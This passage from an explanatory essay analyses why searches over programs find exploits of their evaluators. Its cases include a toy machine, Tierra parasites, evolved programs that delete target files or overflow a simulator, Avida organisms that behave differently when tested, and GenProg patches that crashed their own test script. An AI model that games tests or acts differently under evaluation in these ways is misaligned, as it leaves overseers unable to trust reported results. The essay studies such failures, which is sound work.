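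Bratus and colleagues also describe memory-management bugs that let an attacker write a value to an address the attacker chooses. On the toy machine, removing the instruction that writes to a computed address removed the general exploit, but a bug of this kind could make such writes possible again.

Dullien works through an attack on a small server that stores secrets under passwords. The server runs on a computer much like the toy machine, with 65,536 cells, a separate program and writes to computed addresses. The attacker may flip one bit of memory. In one version of the server, each record contains the address of the next, and the attacker can steal another user's secret with nine inputs. Seven inputs arrange the memory, the flipped bit makes one address point a cell too far, and the last two inputs extract the secret. Each input is two 32-bit numbers, so the nine take 576 bits written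 out in full, of which 448 are set-up. (Many of the numbers are arbitrary, so a program that generated them could be shorter.) Another version keeps its records in a plain array. Dullien proves that the flipped bit gives the attacker no significant advantage in that version, so no exploit of this kind exists at any length.

Dullien adds that the instructions of a weird machine are often extremely awkward to use, and that the attacker has to discover what they do. But he warns that blocking only one technique may create extra work for the attacker only once, because after finding a replacement, the attacker can use it in every later attack on the same target. Similarly, a program search that keeps a library can find an exploit once and reuse it across many tasks on the same virtual machine.

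The set-up for an exploit can also be very short. Johnson (2021), in *Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?*, found a flaw in a universal Turing machine that Marvin Minsky published in 1967. The machine imitates any other Turing machine from a description on its tape. Johnson showed that suitable data on the imitated machine's part of the tape could make the universal machine run a program hidden in that data instead. His example takes about twenty symbols, and roughly two thirds of them are the hidden program, which wipes the user's data. The attack works for nearly every machine that Minsky's could be imitating, because it takes hold during the first step. It is very nearly a general exploit, since only one symbol of the set-up depends on the imitated program, according to whether that first step writes a 0 or a 1.

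The flaw arose because Minsky, to keep his diagram simple, left out the most common rules and let a convention supply them. The convention also supplied about 70 rules that the machine did not need, and the attack uses nearly 30 of them. The shorter description thus gave the machine behaviour that nobody had intended. Johnson thinks the weak boundary between program and data explains only part of the problem, since attackers can also steer a program without changing it. In the toy machine, too, storing the program separately does not protect the verdicts.

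### Is the toy machine rigged?

The length of the general exploit depends partly on the instruction set. The loop fits into 32 bits because its write and increment instructions use the register automatically, without specifying a cell. On Dullien's computer, every instruction specifies the cells it works on. Suppose an operation or a jump distance takes 8 bits there, and an address or a constant takes 16. The same loop, with an extra instruction to store the value "pass", then needs 168 bits. A specific hack needs 40 bits per test, so the general exploit becomes shorter at five tests instead of two. The exploit is also longer than a 120-bit solution, although the solution would grow in this encoding too, by an amount that depends on the task.

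A program that overwrites everything is also more likely to work on the toy machine than on a real computer, where the loop would probably destroy something the evaluator needs and crash the run before the evaluator read any verdicts. Suppose the loop needs 24 more bits, for an instruction and an address, to skip each cell. The exploit then grows to 104 bits if it must avoid three cells, and to 128 bits, longer than the solution, if it must avoid four.

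The general exploit's set-up has a fixed length, so it matters less in the comparison with the specific hack as the number of tests grows. At 20 tests, the general exploit could add 448 bits of set-up before it was as long as the specific hack, and each further test would allow another 24. The number of tests does not affect the comparison with the solution. The general exploit is always 88 bits shorter than the solution, and a set-up like the one in Dullien's example would add several times that many bits if it could not be compressed. Harder tasks with longer solutions allow more set-up. A 5,000-bit solution, for example, is longer than the toy loop and the whole of Dullien's attack combined.

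A search may also fail to find the loop, however short it is. If the search adds one instruction at a time, each specific hack raises the score immediately by passing another test, while the loop's instructions add almost nothing until all three are in place. Rosin (2018) reported that automatic synthesis of general programs with loops had reached only the level of introductory programming assignments, and that identifying the available cues to guide a search towards correct loops was a key challenge. Language models now write such loops routinely, but a search that relies on small random changes may well find the specific hack first.

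## Do real searches find the shortest program?

The length comparison assumes a search that considers every program and returns the shortest one that scores well. Most real searches examine only a tiny part of the space. They start from some program, change it a little and keep the changes that help, so what they find depends on where small changes lead. Short exploits matter little if the search almost never reaches them.

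Some searches come close to finding the shortest program. Bottom-up enumeration tests the smallest programs first and combines them into larger ones. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) uses it to write behaviours for game characters, partly because it avoids the needlessly long programs that genetic programming tends to produce. *Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2025) compares several enumerative tools. One of them, Blaze, always returns the program with the lowest weight, using weights that come with the language. Another, Merlin, finds small programs for easy problems but much larger ones for hard problems.

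On the invented toy machine, there are at most 8.6 billion programs of 32 bits or fewer. A search that tested 1,000 programs a second in order of length would reach the general exploit within about 100 days. It would need nearly 10^26 years to test every program of up to 120 bits, the length of the intended solution. The length argument applies fully to enumeration, even without an explicit penalty, because testing programs in order of length also favours short ones.

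### Why evolved programs grow

Genetic programming, by contrast, tends toward longer programs. Soule, Foster and Dickinson (1996), in *Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, found that without some constraint, programs grow indefinitely, whether or not the growth improves them. Most of the new code had no function. When the researchers removed it, the programs kept growing, mainly through code that had a function but never ran.

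This growth is known as bloat. The textbook chapter *GP Theory and its Applications* defines it as growth without a significant return in fitness, the score that the search is meant to raise, so growth that a hard problem requires doesn't count. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (Trujillo, 2026) tests a new system on formula-fitting tasks that are still difficult for standard genetic programming because of bloat.

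Selection contributes to bloat. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites earlier work in which average growth was proportional to the strength of selection and stopped when the search did not use fitness. Several theories try to explain why selection favours longer programs, but none is generally accepted.

One explanation for program growth is that crossover, which replaces a random branch of one program with a branch from another, often does damage. If a program contains a lot of inactive code, the replaced branch is more likely to be inactive, and the offspring then keeps its parent's score. Soule later tested this idea on three problems for a dissertation and concluded that the effect was a definite cause of growth but did not account for all of it.

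Soule attributes the rest to "removal bias". Inactive code tends to sit in small branches. Replacing an inactive branch leaves the score unchanged, and the new branch is larger on average, so offspring that keep their parent's score tend to be longer. In a more recent theory, crossover doesn't change the average program size but produces many tiny programs. Selection discards these because they can't solve anything, which raises the average.

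An evolved program with thousands of bits of padding is not the shortest. But the padding doesn't affect the score, so the program's total length is a poor guide to the length of the code that does. For example, a 32-bit exploit gets the same score with 10,000 bits of dead code after it.

### What parsimony pressure does to size and success

Soule and colleagues compared two remedies, deleting non-functional code and penalising long programs. Only the penalty kept size within bounds. In its usual form, this parsimony pressure replaces the fitness f(x) of a program x with

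f(x) − c × (size of x),

where c is a constant that the user sets. According to the textbook chapter, programs still bloat wildly if c is too small. If it is too large, the search almost ignores fitness and settles on programs that are extremely small and useless. A good value depends on the problem and on the language.

Poli and McPhee, whose work the chapter describes, recalculate c in every generation as

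c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size).

This is the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from size. With this value of c, the covariance between size and adjusted fitness is Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size), which is zero, so selection no longer favours long programs or short ones. They tried the method on a standard test problem, the 6-multiplexer, over 500 generations. In one set of runs, they left size uncontrolled until it reached 250 and then held it there. With a variant, they could make the average size follow any curve they chose, including a wave between 100 and 200.

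Those plots track only program size, and the effect on success is less uniform. *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure* (1998) reports that parsimony pressure often worsens average performance because some populations fail, which hides the good results of the others. An average over runs is therefore a poor guide to how a length penalty affects any one run.

*On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for parsimony pressure as well. It derives a bound on the error of evolved formulas on new data. One term of the bound is the logarithm of the number of program shapes that the size limit allows. Bloat increases this term, and parsimony pressure counteracts the increase. The reasoning resembles that of the Occam bound and has the same weakness when the evaluator records the wrong errors.

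### Short cores without a penalty

Suppose a search draws 1,000-bit programs at random and doesn't penalise length. On the toy machine, any program that begins with the 32-bit loop is an exploit, because the loop never exits and whatever follows it never runs. The remaining 968 bits can be anything, so there are 2^968 such programs. If the 120-bit solution ends with an instruction to stop, the 880 bits after it can also be anything, so 2^880 programs begin with that solution. The exploits outnumber the solutions by 2^88 to one, the same odds that the simplicity prior gave.

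In general, a working core of L bits in a program of N bits leaves N − L bits free and so appears in about 2^(N−L) programs. There are 2^N programs altogether, so the core's share is

2^(N−L) / 2^N = 2^(−L),

and N drops out. This effect is called multiplicity. It means that dropping the penalty need not drop the bias. The calculation does require the free bits to be harmless, which is easy in a language that has a stop instruction or some other way of skipping code. In a language where everything runs, random extra code would usually spoil the result.

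The textbook chapter reports that among programs built from a single kind of logic gate, the share that computes each of the 256 possible functions of three inputs settles to a fixed value as the programs grow. Researchers have proved similar results for several other limited languages. These results agree with the calculation, in which the share doesn't depend on N, but they don't show that the shares match 2^(−L).

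Multiplicity offers another explanation for bloat. Most programs with any given score are long because most programs are long. A search that samples freely will therefore drift towards long programs, but most often ones with short cores.

The same calculation has led to a dispute about Solomonoff's prior, which already weights each program by 2^(−L). *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, an online discussion, starts with a 1,000-bit program. Adding 1,000 bits of dead code gives nearly 2^1000 2,000-bit programs that make the same prediction. A rival prediction whose shortest program is 2,000 bits long has only one program of that length. The questioner concludes that simple predictions are exponentially favoured before any weighting, and that the weighting seems to favour them again.

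One reply is that the rival can have dead code too. The prior has no maximum length, so every addition to the short program has a counterpart for the long one, and the ratio between their weights remains 2^1000. Another reply is that padding adds little to the short program's weight. If it takes G bits to mark where the dead code begins and ends, the 1000-bit program has 2^(1000−G) padded versions that are 2000 bits long, each with a weight of 2^(−2000). Their total weight is 2^(−1000−G), compared with 2^(−1000) for the original program. With a ten-bit marker, these versions add about a thousandth to the original weight. If the markers are themselves prefix-free, Kraft's inequality implies that padded versions of all lengths can at most double the weight.

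So the prior does not count simplicity twice. The questioner was right, though, that if all programs up to some enormous length get equal weight, short cores dominate simply because more programs contain them, and the result is practically the same as Solomonoff's. Another participant argues that exponential decay is the mildest penalty possible, since the number of programs grows exponentially with length and the weights must have a finite sum. This applies only to the average weight at each length, so a prior can still give a few long programs much more weight.

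However, a working search could count length twice. If it drew long programs at random, removed their dead code and then weighted what was left by 2^(−L), the combined weight would be 2^(−2L), and the odds in favour of the exploit would rise from 2^88 to 2^176.

### What a search can reach

Genetic programming edits existing programs rather than drawing whole programs at random, and each edit usually has to improve the program's score soon to survive. The search can therefore find an exploit one edit away from a current program before it finds a shorter exploit many edits away.

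Suppose a search on the toy machine adds one random string of bits at a time and keeps it only if the score rises. A random 24-bit string writes "pass" to one of the 20 tests' verdict cells about once in 840,000 tries. Finding all 20 writes takes about 60 million tries on average, because each success leaves fewer useful writes to find. The 32-bit general exploit is a loop that raises the score only when it is complete, and a random 32-bit string matches it once in 4.3 billion tries. The search would therefore reach a perfect score about 70 times sooner with the 480-bit specific hack than with the general exploit.

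The order can change if the search also keeps additions that do nothing. Finding the first two instructions of the loop would then take about 256 tries each, and finding the jump with its distance about 65,500. That is some 66,000 tries in all, on the generous assumption that every piece lands in the right place and stays there until the next one arrives. A length penalty favours the finished loop, but it blocks this way of building it, because it removes pieces that don't yet raise the score.

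Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018), in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover*, proved that a length penalty can block a search in this way. Their programs are just collections of symbols, and each variable can appear in a positive or a negative form. In one test problem, a variable earns a point when its positive symbols outnumber its negative ones by at least c. The search makes one random change at a time and rejects any change that lowers the score or lengthens the program without raising the score.

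When c is 2, a variable with no symbols needs two positive ones. Adding the first doesn't improve the score and makes the program longer, so the search rejects it. While the program still contains useless symbols, the search can replace one of them with a symbol the variable needs, but the penalty also favours deleting them. Once they are gone, the search is stuck forever. If the program begins with as many symbols as there are variables, about 37% of the variables start with none, according to the formula of Kötzing and colleagues.

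In experiments without the penalty, the search solved this problem efficiently. But on another problem, which gave extra credit for larger majorities, the search needed the penalty and failed without it because of bloat. A version with crossover solved both problems under the penalty by joining two whole programs and then trimming the result. Crossover would help less with the toy loop, because it combines parts that have already proved useful in different programs, and the parts of the loop are useless separately.

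Software testers who use fuzzing face a similar question. A candidate program is an input to the virtual machine and the evaluator, and an exploit is an input that triggers a fault. Mayo and Armstrong (2011), in *Tradeoffs in Targeted Fuzzing of Cyber Systems by Defenders and Attackers*, point out that almost all long inputs have no description much shorter than themselves. A tester who draws long inputs at random has practically no chance of hitting a particular one. If the tester instead draws short descriptions and runs the inputs they generate, finding a fault-triggering input with a k-bit description takes about 2^k tries. For a 1,000-bit input with a 20-bit description, that is about a million tries.

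This explains why such faults are easier to find. Mayo and Armstrong suggest only as a hypothesis that they are also more common, based on the observation that faults often come from unusual "corner case" inputs. In their example, a simple password is easy to guess, but nothing forces the owner to choose one.

They also suggest measuring an input's complexity relative to something the tester already has. This is an edit distance, the length of the shortest instruction that turns one string into the other. When a search starts from an existing program, edit distance is probably a better guide to what it will find than total length. Deleting a line takes few bits to describe however long the program is, which fits the deletions that Qi and colleagues found among automatic repairs. A long exploit can therefore be closer to the current program than a short one.

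Researchers could test directly how much a search's result depends on the path it took. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) describes how to restart evolution from saved populations to find out which earlier events made a later success likely. Its demonstration evolves 500 programs for 200 generations to label whole numbers as small, large or neither. Researchers could use the same method to find out whether a search was bound to find an exploit or needed a lucky earlier change.

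### What "simple" means in a neural network

Training a neural network is also a search by small steps, and it tends to find simple functions even though there is usually no explicit penalty on program length. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that multiplicity contributes here too. If a network's weights are drawn at random, simple functions come up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability can fall roughly exponentially with measures of its complexity, which resembles the 2^(−L) of the simplicity prior.

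The strength of the bias depends on the network. The same review describes a "chaotic" regime in which the bias is weaker and the networks generalise worse. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 design whose units respond to their inputs in a special way that biases the network towards complex functions. It also cites a 2026 study of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers' bias towards simple functions was so strong that the researchers could construct noisy data sets the transformers failed to learn from.

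Researchers agree less on what "simple" means. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. It cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that relates the size of the weights to the size of a logic circuit. But a circuit without loops can be far larger than a program that does the same job. For example, the toy exploit takes 32 bits as a program, but a circuit would need a separate part for each of the 65,536 memory cells.

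*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) objects that description length is hard to measure for neural networks, and uses the degree of a polynomial instead. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) questions whether the complexity networks avoid is the same as complexity in a symbolic language. None of these measures is program length in a language the designer chose, so a network's preference for simple functions is not direct evidence that it prefers short programs.

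Parity problems show how much the two can differ. Suppose the task is to say whether an odd number of ten specific inputs out of 100 are switched on. A program needs only a short loop and a list of ten positions, at about 7 bits each. As a polynomial, with each input coded as 1 or −1, the rule is the product of the ten inputs, so it has degree ten. Training has trouble with such rules because, when the inputs are random, knowing any nine of the ten doesn't help predict the answer. *Sometimes less is more* describes this lack of useful intermediate steps as the key obstacle, and cites a 2025 proof by Shoshani and Shamir that for one simple type of network the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the rule. A step-by-step search has the same difficulty with the toy machine's loop.

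## What have artificial life and genetic programming shown?

Researchers have evolved programs on virtual machines for more than thirty years, and some of these programs were short exploits. But few researchers report the programs' length, and fewer report whether the search penalised length. The most detailed measurements come from Tierra, a system in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time.

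### Parasites in Tierra

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes Tierra as a virtual machine with room for about 60,000 instructions of 5 bits each. It runs each program for a short turn, occasionally flips a random bit, and removes programs once its memory is 80% full, starting mostly with the oldest and the most error-prone. A program can read and run code anywhere in memory, but it can write only to its own block and to one it has reserved for its offspring.

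Tierra's programs contain no numerical addresses. A jump or a call includes a short pattern, and the machine continues at the nearest complementary pattern, normally within 200 to 400 instructions. A program can therefore run its neighbour's code without storing the neighbour's location, whereas on the toy machine every address added 16 bits to a program.

Ray wrote the first program by hand. It has 80 instructions, or 400 bits. It finds its beginning and end from marker patterns and subtracts their addresses to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that size and calls a routine that copies the program there one instruction at a time.

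A single flipped bit can turn the pattern that marks the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The mutant then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring lack the copying routine. When an offspring calls the routine, the machine finds the matching pattern in a neighbour, and the neighbour's code makes the copy. Ray calls these short programs parasites. They typically appear within the first few million instructions of a run.

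A parasite has an advantage where the machine favours small programs. In such runs, all programs get turns of the same length, so a program that needs fewer steps per copy leaves more offspring. The ancestor needs 813 steps for each copy after the first, and about 800 of these are used to copy its instructions, at about 10 steps each. At the same rate, copying a parasite takes about 450 steps.

The advantage depends on having neighbours, because a parasite cannot reproduce alone. When the 80-instruction programs become scarce, most parasites have none within range. Their calls fail, and the errors cause them to be removed sooner. The 80-instruction programs then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

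In some runs, programs of 79 instructions took over, and at least some of these resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant programs, it reproduced a little and then died out. Later, a 51-instruction parasite coexisted with the resistant programs. It differed from the 45-instruction parasite in one place, where seven instructions had replaced one, so getting past the defence took 30 more bits. Ray tried fourteen other parasites of the same length against the same resistant program, and all failed.

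Ray also found an 80-instruction program that exploited parasites and differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs this program's copying code, the code keeps control and replaces the location and size stored in the parasite's processor with the program's. The parasite's processor then makes copies of the longer program. Programs of this kind were no shorter than the ancestor, but they drove the parasites to extinction on a machine that favoured small size.

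The parasite's method is general, since one call works on any neighbour with the matching pattern. The borrowed code adds nothing to the parasite's length, just as the library code that attackers reuse adds nothing to the length of their exploits. The parasites therefore show that selection for size can favour programs that use other programs' code. They do not show cheating on a test, because Tierra has no external evaluator to score programs on a task. A program succeeds by leaving copies of itself.

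### Tierra with and without selection for size

To test the effect of size, Ray switched off mutation and ran pairs of Tierra's self-copying programs against each other. A program of 79 instructions coexisted stably with rivals of 80 and 81. It had no clear advantage until the rival had 90 instructions, and it took about 6 million instructions of running time to eliminate a rival of 93. It eliminated one rival of 89 in under a million, because that program needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself. A difference of a few instructions had little effect, and running time mattered more than length. Tierra penalizes length only indirectly, because longer programs take longer to copy.

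Over longer periods, even this indirect penalty shortened programs a great deal. At the highest mutation rate that the populations could reliably survive, programs shrank from 80 instructions to between 22 and 30 in as little as 300 million instructions of running time. In runs that differed only in their random numbers, programs stopped shrinking at different sizes, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions, however long the runs continued. So at least some of these populations had settled on programs longer than the shortest available.

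The 22-instruction program is Ray's example of a more efficient copying algorithm. It copies itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. It is also less than half as long as the first parasite, which was itself shorter than the ancestor that Ray wrote. The ancestor could be shortened a lot because 48 of its 80 instructions served only as patterns, and Ray says that his design was not particularly clever. In a program search, too, an exploit that is shorter than every solution found so far may be longer than a solution not yet found.

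Ray could remove the preference for small programs by giving each program running time in proportion to its length. Programs then stayed at eighty-odd instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another million or two, they jumped to between about 400 and 800 instructions long, and later runs of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions showed no further large change in size. When Ray favoured large programs instead, their length usually levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, though in one run it passed 23,000.

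Ray's runs are not a controlled test of selection for small size, because in the long size-neutral runs he also let the machine search up to 10,000 instructions away for a matching pattern, compared with the usual 200 to 400. He studied the relations between programs in detail only in populations under selection for small size. His results therefore don't show whether parasites would do as well without that selection.

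One of Ray's programs came closer to exploiting the machine itself. After a run of fifteen billion instructions, he examined a 36-instruction program that did the work of its copying loop three times per pass, which saved steps on checking and jumping back. It also had an adaptation that doubled its share of processor time but made each pass less efficient by adding three steps.

### Exploits in evolutionary computing

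For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic asked researchers for stories about evolving programs that had surprised them, and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The collection introduces its stories about badly specified scores by stating that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the desired outcome. This is close to the description-length argument, but the collection presents it as a lesson from experience and has no measurements of program length.

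In an experiment in program repair, many evolved programs suddenly had perfect scores after several generations, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the target output files, and the evaluator gave full marks when those files were missing, so the rest of the population got perfect scores too.

In another repair project, the evaluator limited how much processor time a program could use. The search produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

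In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would bring a landing aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to a braking cable, and a simulator calculated the forces. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The programs produced a force so large that the number no longer fitted in memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore calculated no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and reported a perfect landing.

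The tests can also contain a pattern that lets a program score well without learning the task. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat. The researchers changed which objects were safe every generation but always alternated food and poison. Networks evolved that ignored most of their sensory input and did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. The researchers solved the problem by presenting the objects in random order.

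In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved network exploited its opponents' software by playing squares extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which lost them the match.

The last case comes from Avida, a platform for experiments with self-copying programs. These programs run faster, and so copy themselves faster, if they perform certain tasks. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent this kind of improvement so that he could study another effect. The system tested each new mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady at first but then rose again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs.

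Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. This slowed the rise but didn't stop it, because some programs began to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

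The collection mentions no size penalty in any of these cases and gives no program lengths. The middle column of the table is therefore inferred from how each exploit works, except for the neural networks, which the collection describes as having almost no connections.

| Case | Was the exploit shorter than an honest program? | General or specific? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted target files | Probably, since deleting files takes few instructions | General: one deletion defeats every test |
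| Sleeping programs | Probably | General: sleeping evades the time limit on any test |
| Aircraft landing | Probably, since it needs no fine control | General: it worked for different aircraft |
| Alternating food and poison | Yes, with almost no connections | General: one rule covers any number of objects |
| Five-in-a-row | Unclear | General against opponents that enlarge the board |
| Avida with fixed inputs | No, the check is extra code | Specific to one set of inputs |
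| Avida with random inputs | Probably not | General, but it works only some of the time |

Avida is the exception to the length argument. The check made a program longer, but the system eliminated the shorter version without it. A length penalty would have counted against the check, though probably by far too little to outweigh elimination. As the toy machine would suggest, randomising the inputs stopped an exploit that depended on particular tests, and one that stored nothing about the tests took its place.

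Once one program had deleted the files, the score no longer distinguished between the programs, so a length penalty would have decided which one won. The shortest program might not have been the one that deleted the files. The search could then have returned a useless program that contained no exploit, and reading its code would not have revealed what had gone wrong.

In one experiment, being small was part of the exploit. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground undetected between time steps, and the simulator then pushed them out with a force that moved the robot along. Part of the researchers' fix was to raise the minimum size. The experiment involved body size, but a penalty on program length could cause similar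 trouble if an evaluator handles very small programs differently.

Another anecdote supports the idea that multiplicity affects what a search finds. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for two-wheeled robots that had to reach a light. A well-known design steers smoothly towards the light, but many of the evolved robots spun their way there. Analysis showed that settings that produced spinning took up an extremely large part of the search space, while the smooth design required a delicate balance and took up very little. Spinning was a legitimate solution and worked better at high speed. Feldt's search found its overflow quickly, which suggests that huge forces were also easy to find, but nobody measured how many programs produced them.

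These anecdotes can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur. The organisers asked for surprises, so searches that returned what their designers wanted were less likely to be submitted. Exploits that nobody noticed are also missing. The collection proposes a survey to find out how often practitioners encounter such results.

### Suspiciously small programs that worked

A very short program with a perfect score may also be correct. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes an example from EC-Star, a system that spreads genetic programming over many computers. Babak Hodjat tested it on a multiplexer problem, in which some input bits determine which of the others the program should output. EC-Star produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules for the task.

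The experimenters suspected that the small solution was exploiting a bug in the scoring, so they tested it on every possible combination of inputs. This is practical for a multiplexer because the number of combinations is limited (64 for six inputs). The solution passed every case. When the experimenters examined the code, they found that EC-Star's logic engine applied rules in a particular order, and that the evolved program relied on this order to avoid spelling out some conditions.

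The program was therefore a true solution, and there was no exploit to classify as general or specific. The collection doesn't record whether EC-Star penalised size. The program was short because the virtual machine did part of the work, which didn't count towards the program's length. The eleven-character BF program for reversing a list benefited from its interpreter in the same way. A designer who rejected programs merely for being suspiciously short would have rejected both.

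A solution that relies on its machine is safe only while the machine stays the same. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations one of them did so perfectly. But it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, its performance got worse, apparently because of subtle electromagnetic effects between the parts. The circuit did distinguish the signals, so it wasn't cheating, but it failed under conditions that the evaluator hadn't tested.

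### What GenProg's repairs did

Automated program repair provides counts as well as anecdotes. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues) describes a system that takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and evolves edited versions until one passes every test. The system edits whole statements and writes no new ones. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps two statements, each with equal probability.

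GenProg needs tests of a program's normal behaviour as well as a test that exposes the bug. Le Goues and colleagues give the example of a web server that a malicious request can crash. A version that ignores all requests doesn't crash, so it passes the test for the bug. With both kinds of test, GenProg repaired the server by copying in a check that the program already used elsewhere.

GenProg guides its search with a score that comes from the tests and includes no penalty for length. Length matters only after the search has succeeded, when GenProg removes edits until removing any other would make a test fail. This reduces the patch (the set of changes), not the program as a whole.

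The mutations are biased, however. Suppose a program has 1,000 statements and GenProg is about to change one of them. It has a one in three chance of deleting the statement and a one in 3,000 chance of inserting a particular other statement. A specific insertion is therefore about 1,000 times less likely than a deletion, which is the same ratio a simplicity prior would give for a difference of 10 bits. The gap is smaller if many insertions would repair the fault equally well.

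In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs for 8 dollars each. The study was large for its time. According to SIGEVO's notice of a prize for the work, *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014), the bugs came from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests.

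Qi and colleagues later applied the published patches and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 of the 414 patches produced correct outputs for all the test inputs, and these covered 18 of the 55 bugs. The other 304 had passed because the evaluator was faulty.

Two of the eight programs accounted for most of these false passes. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported success, and 137 of the 155 accepted patches gave wrong output. For PHP, a programming language, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version, so a patch could change the behaviour of its own evaluator. If the patch made the script crash in a certain way or finish with the wrong exit code, GenProg recorded a pass. Of the 167 patches it accepted for PHP, 138 failed at least one test when Qi and colleagues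 ran the tests properly.

The PHP patches are probably the best-documented exploits of an evaluator from this period. A patch that made the test script crash every time would have passed any number of tests. The search had no length penalty, and Qi and colleagues don't compare the lengths of these patches with those of correct repairs. Length may have had little to do with why the search found them, because an edit that breaks a language interpreter is easy to find by chance.

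### Deleting the feature that fails

The 110 patches that actually passed the tests were mostly wrong too. Qi and colleagues judged 5 of them correct, so GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 105 bugs. Of those 105, 36 were deliberate changes to the software's behaviour rather than bugs. Of the 110 patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting a single statement or block, or to inserting a single return or exit command, though some looked more complicated.

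Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so deleting the feature removed the failure. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. A patch for libtiff removed a faulty overflow check and brought back a security hole that could let an attacker run code remotely. Other patches deleted the code that initialized a variable, so the program might pass if the memory happened to contain a suitable value, but fail on another computer.

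Qi and colleagues built Kali to find out how much deletion alone could achieve. It can delete a statement or block, force a condition to always be true or false, or make a function return early, and it accepts the result if all tests pass. The table compares Kali with GenProg and two related systems, AE and RSRepair, the latter of which searches at random.

| System | Bugs tried | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
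| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali matched or beat the more elaborate systems with fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for any bug, while the other systems seem to have had tens of thousands. A choice among 1,700 patches takes 11 bits, so for 27 of the 105 bugs, about 11 bits of change to the existing program were enough to pass every test. For the other 78, none of Kali's deletions passed, so even these weak tests blocked the exploit in most cases.

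Kali has no length penalty either, but it searches only small edits, which has a similar effect. The deletions were probably shorter than the correct repairs in most cases, because the human patches usually changed or added program logic. For two of the three bugs that Kali fixed correctly, however, the developers' own patch also just deleted an "if" statement, so the short edit was the intended solution.

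The deletions were specific hacks, because each one had to target the faulty feature of a particular program, and a patch for one bug did not work on another. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so a general exploit would have been no shorter than a specific hack, as with a single test on the toy machine.

As expected, more tests defeated hacks of this kind, but they did not lead the search to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the evaluator, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs with the same random seeds. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added another test for each of those two bugs, GenProg found no patches.

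Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. GenProg may have been unable to produce the correct repair, since it can only rearrange statements the program already contains. A later system, SPR, searched a space containing correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have produced only three of those. The score also gave the search almost no guidance. In most cases the faulty program failed just one test, so a candidate either scored the same as before or passed every test. This would explain why RSRepair, which searches randomly, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

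Other programs had the same problem. Qi and colleagues cite a study that ran GenProg, Kali and a third system on 224 bugs in Java programs. Its researchers examined 42 of the patches that passed the tests and found only 8 that were undoubtedly correct. Wrong programs also pass tests in newer work, including a few in the 2025 EvilGenie experiments.

Qi and colleagues describe Prophet, a system that learned what successful patches tend to look like from a large database of human changes to open-source software, and tried the most promising candidates first. It found correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs, compared with GenProg's two. SPR had no such model, but the first patch it found was correct for 12 bugs. Most of the improvement over GenProg therefore seems to have come from a search space that contained more correct patches, with the learned preference adding a little more.

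## What happens when a language model proposes the programs?

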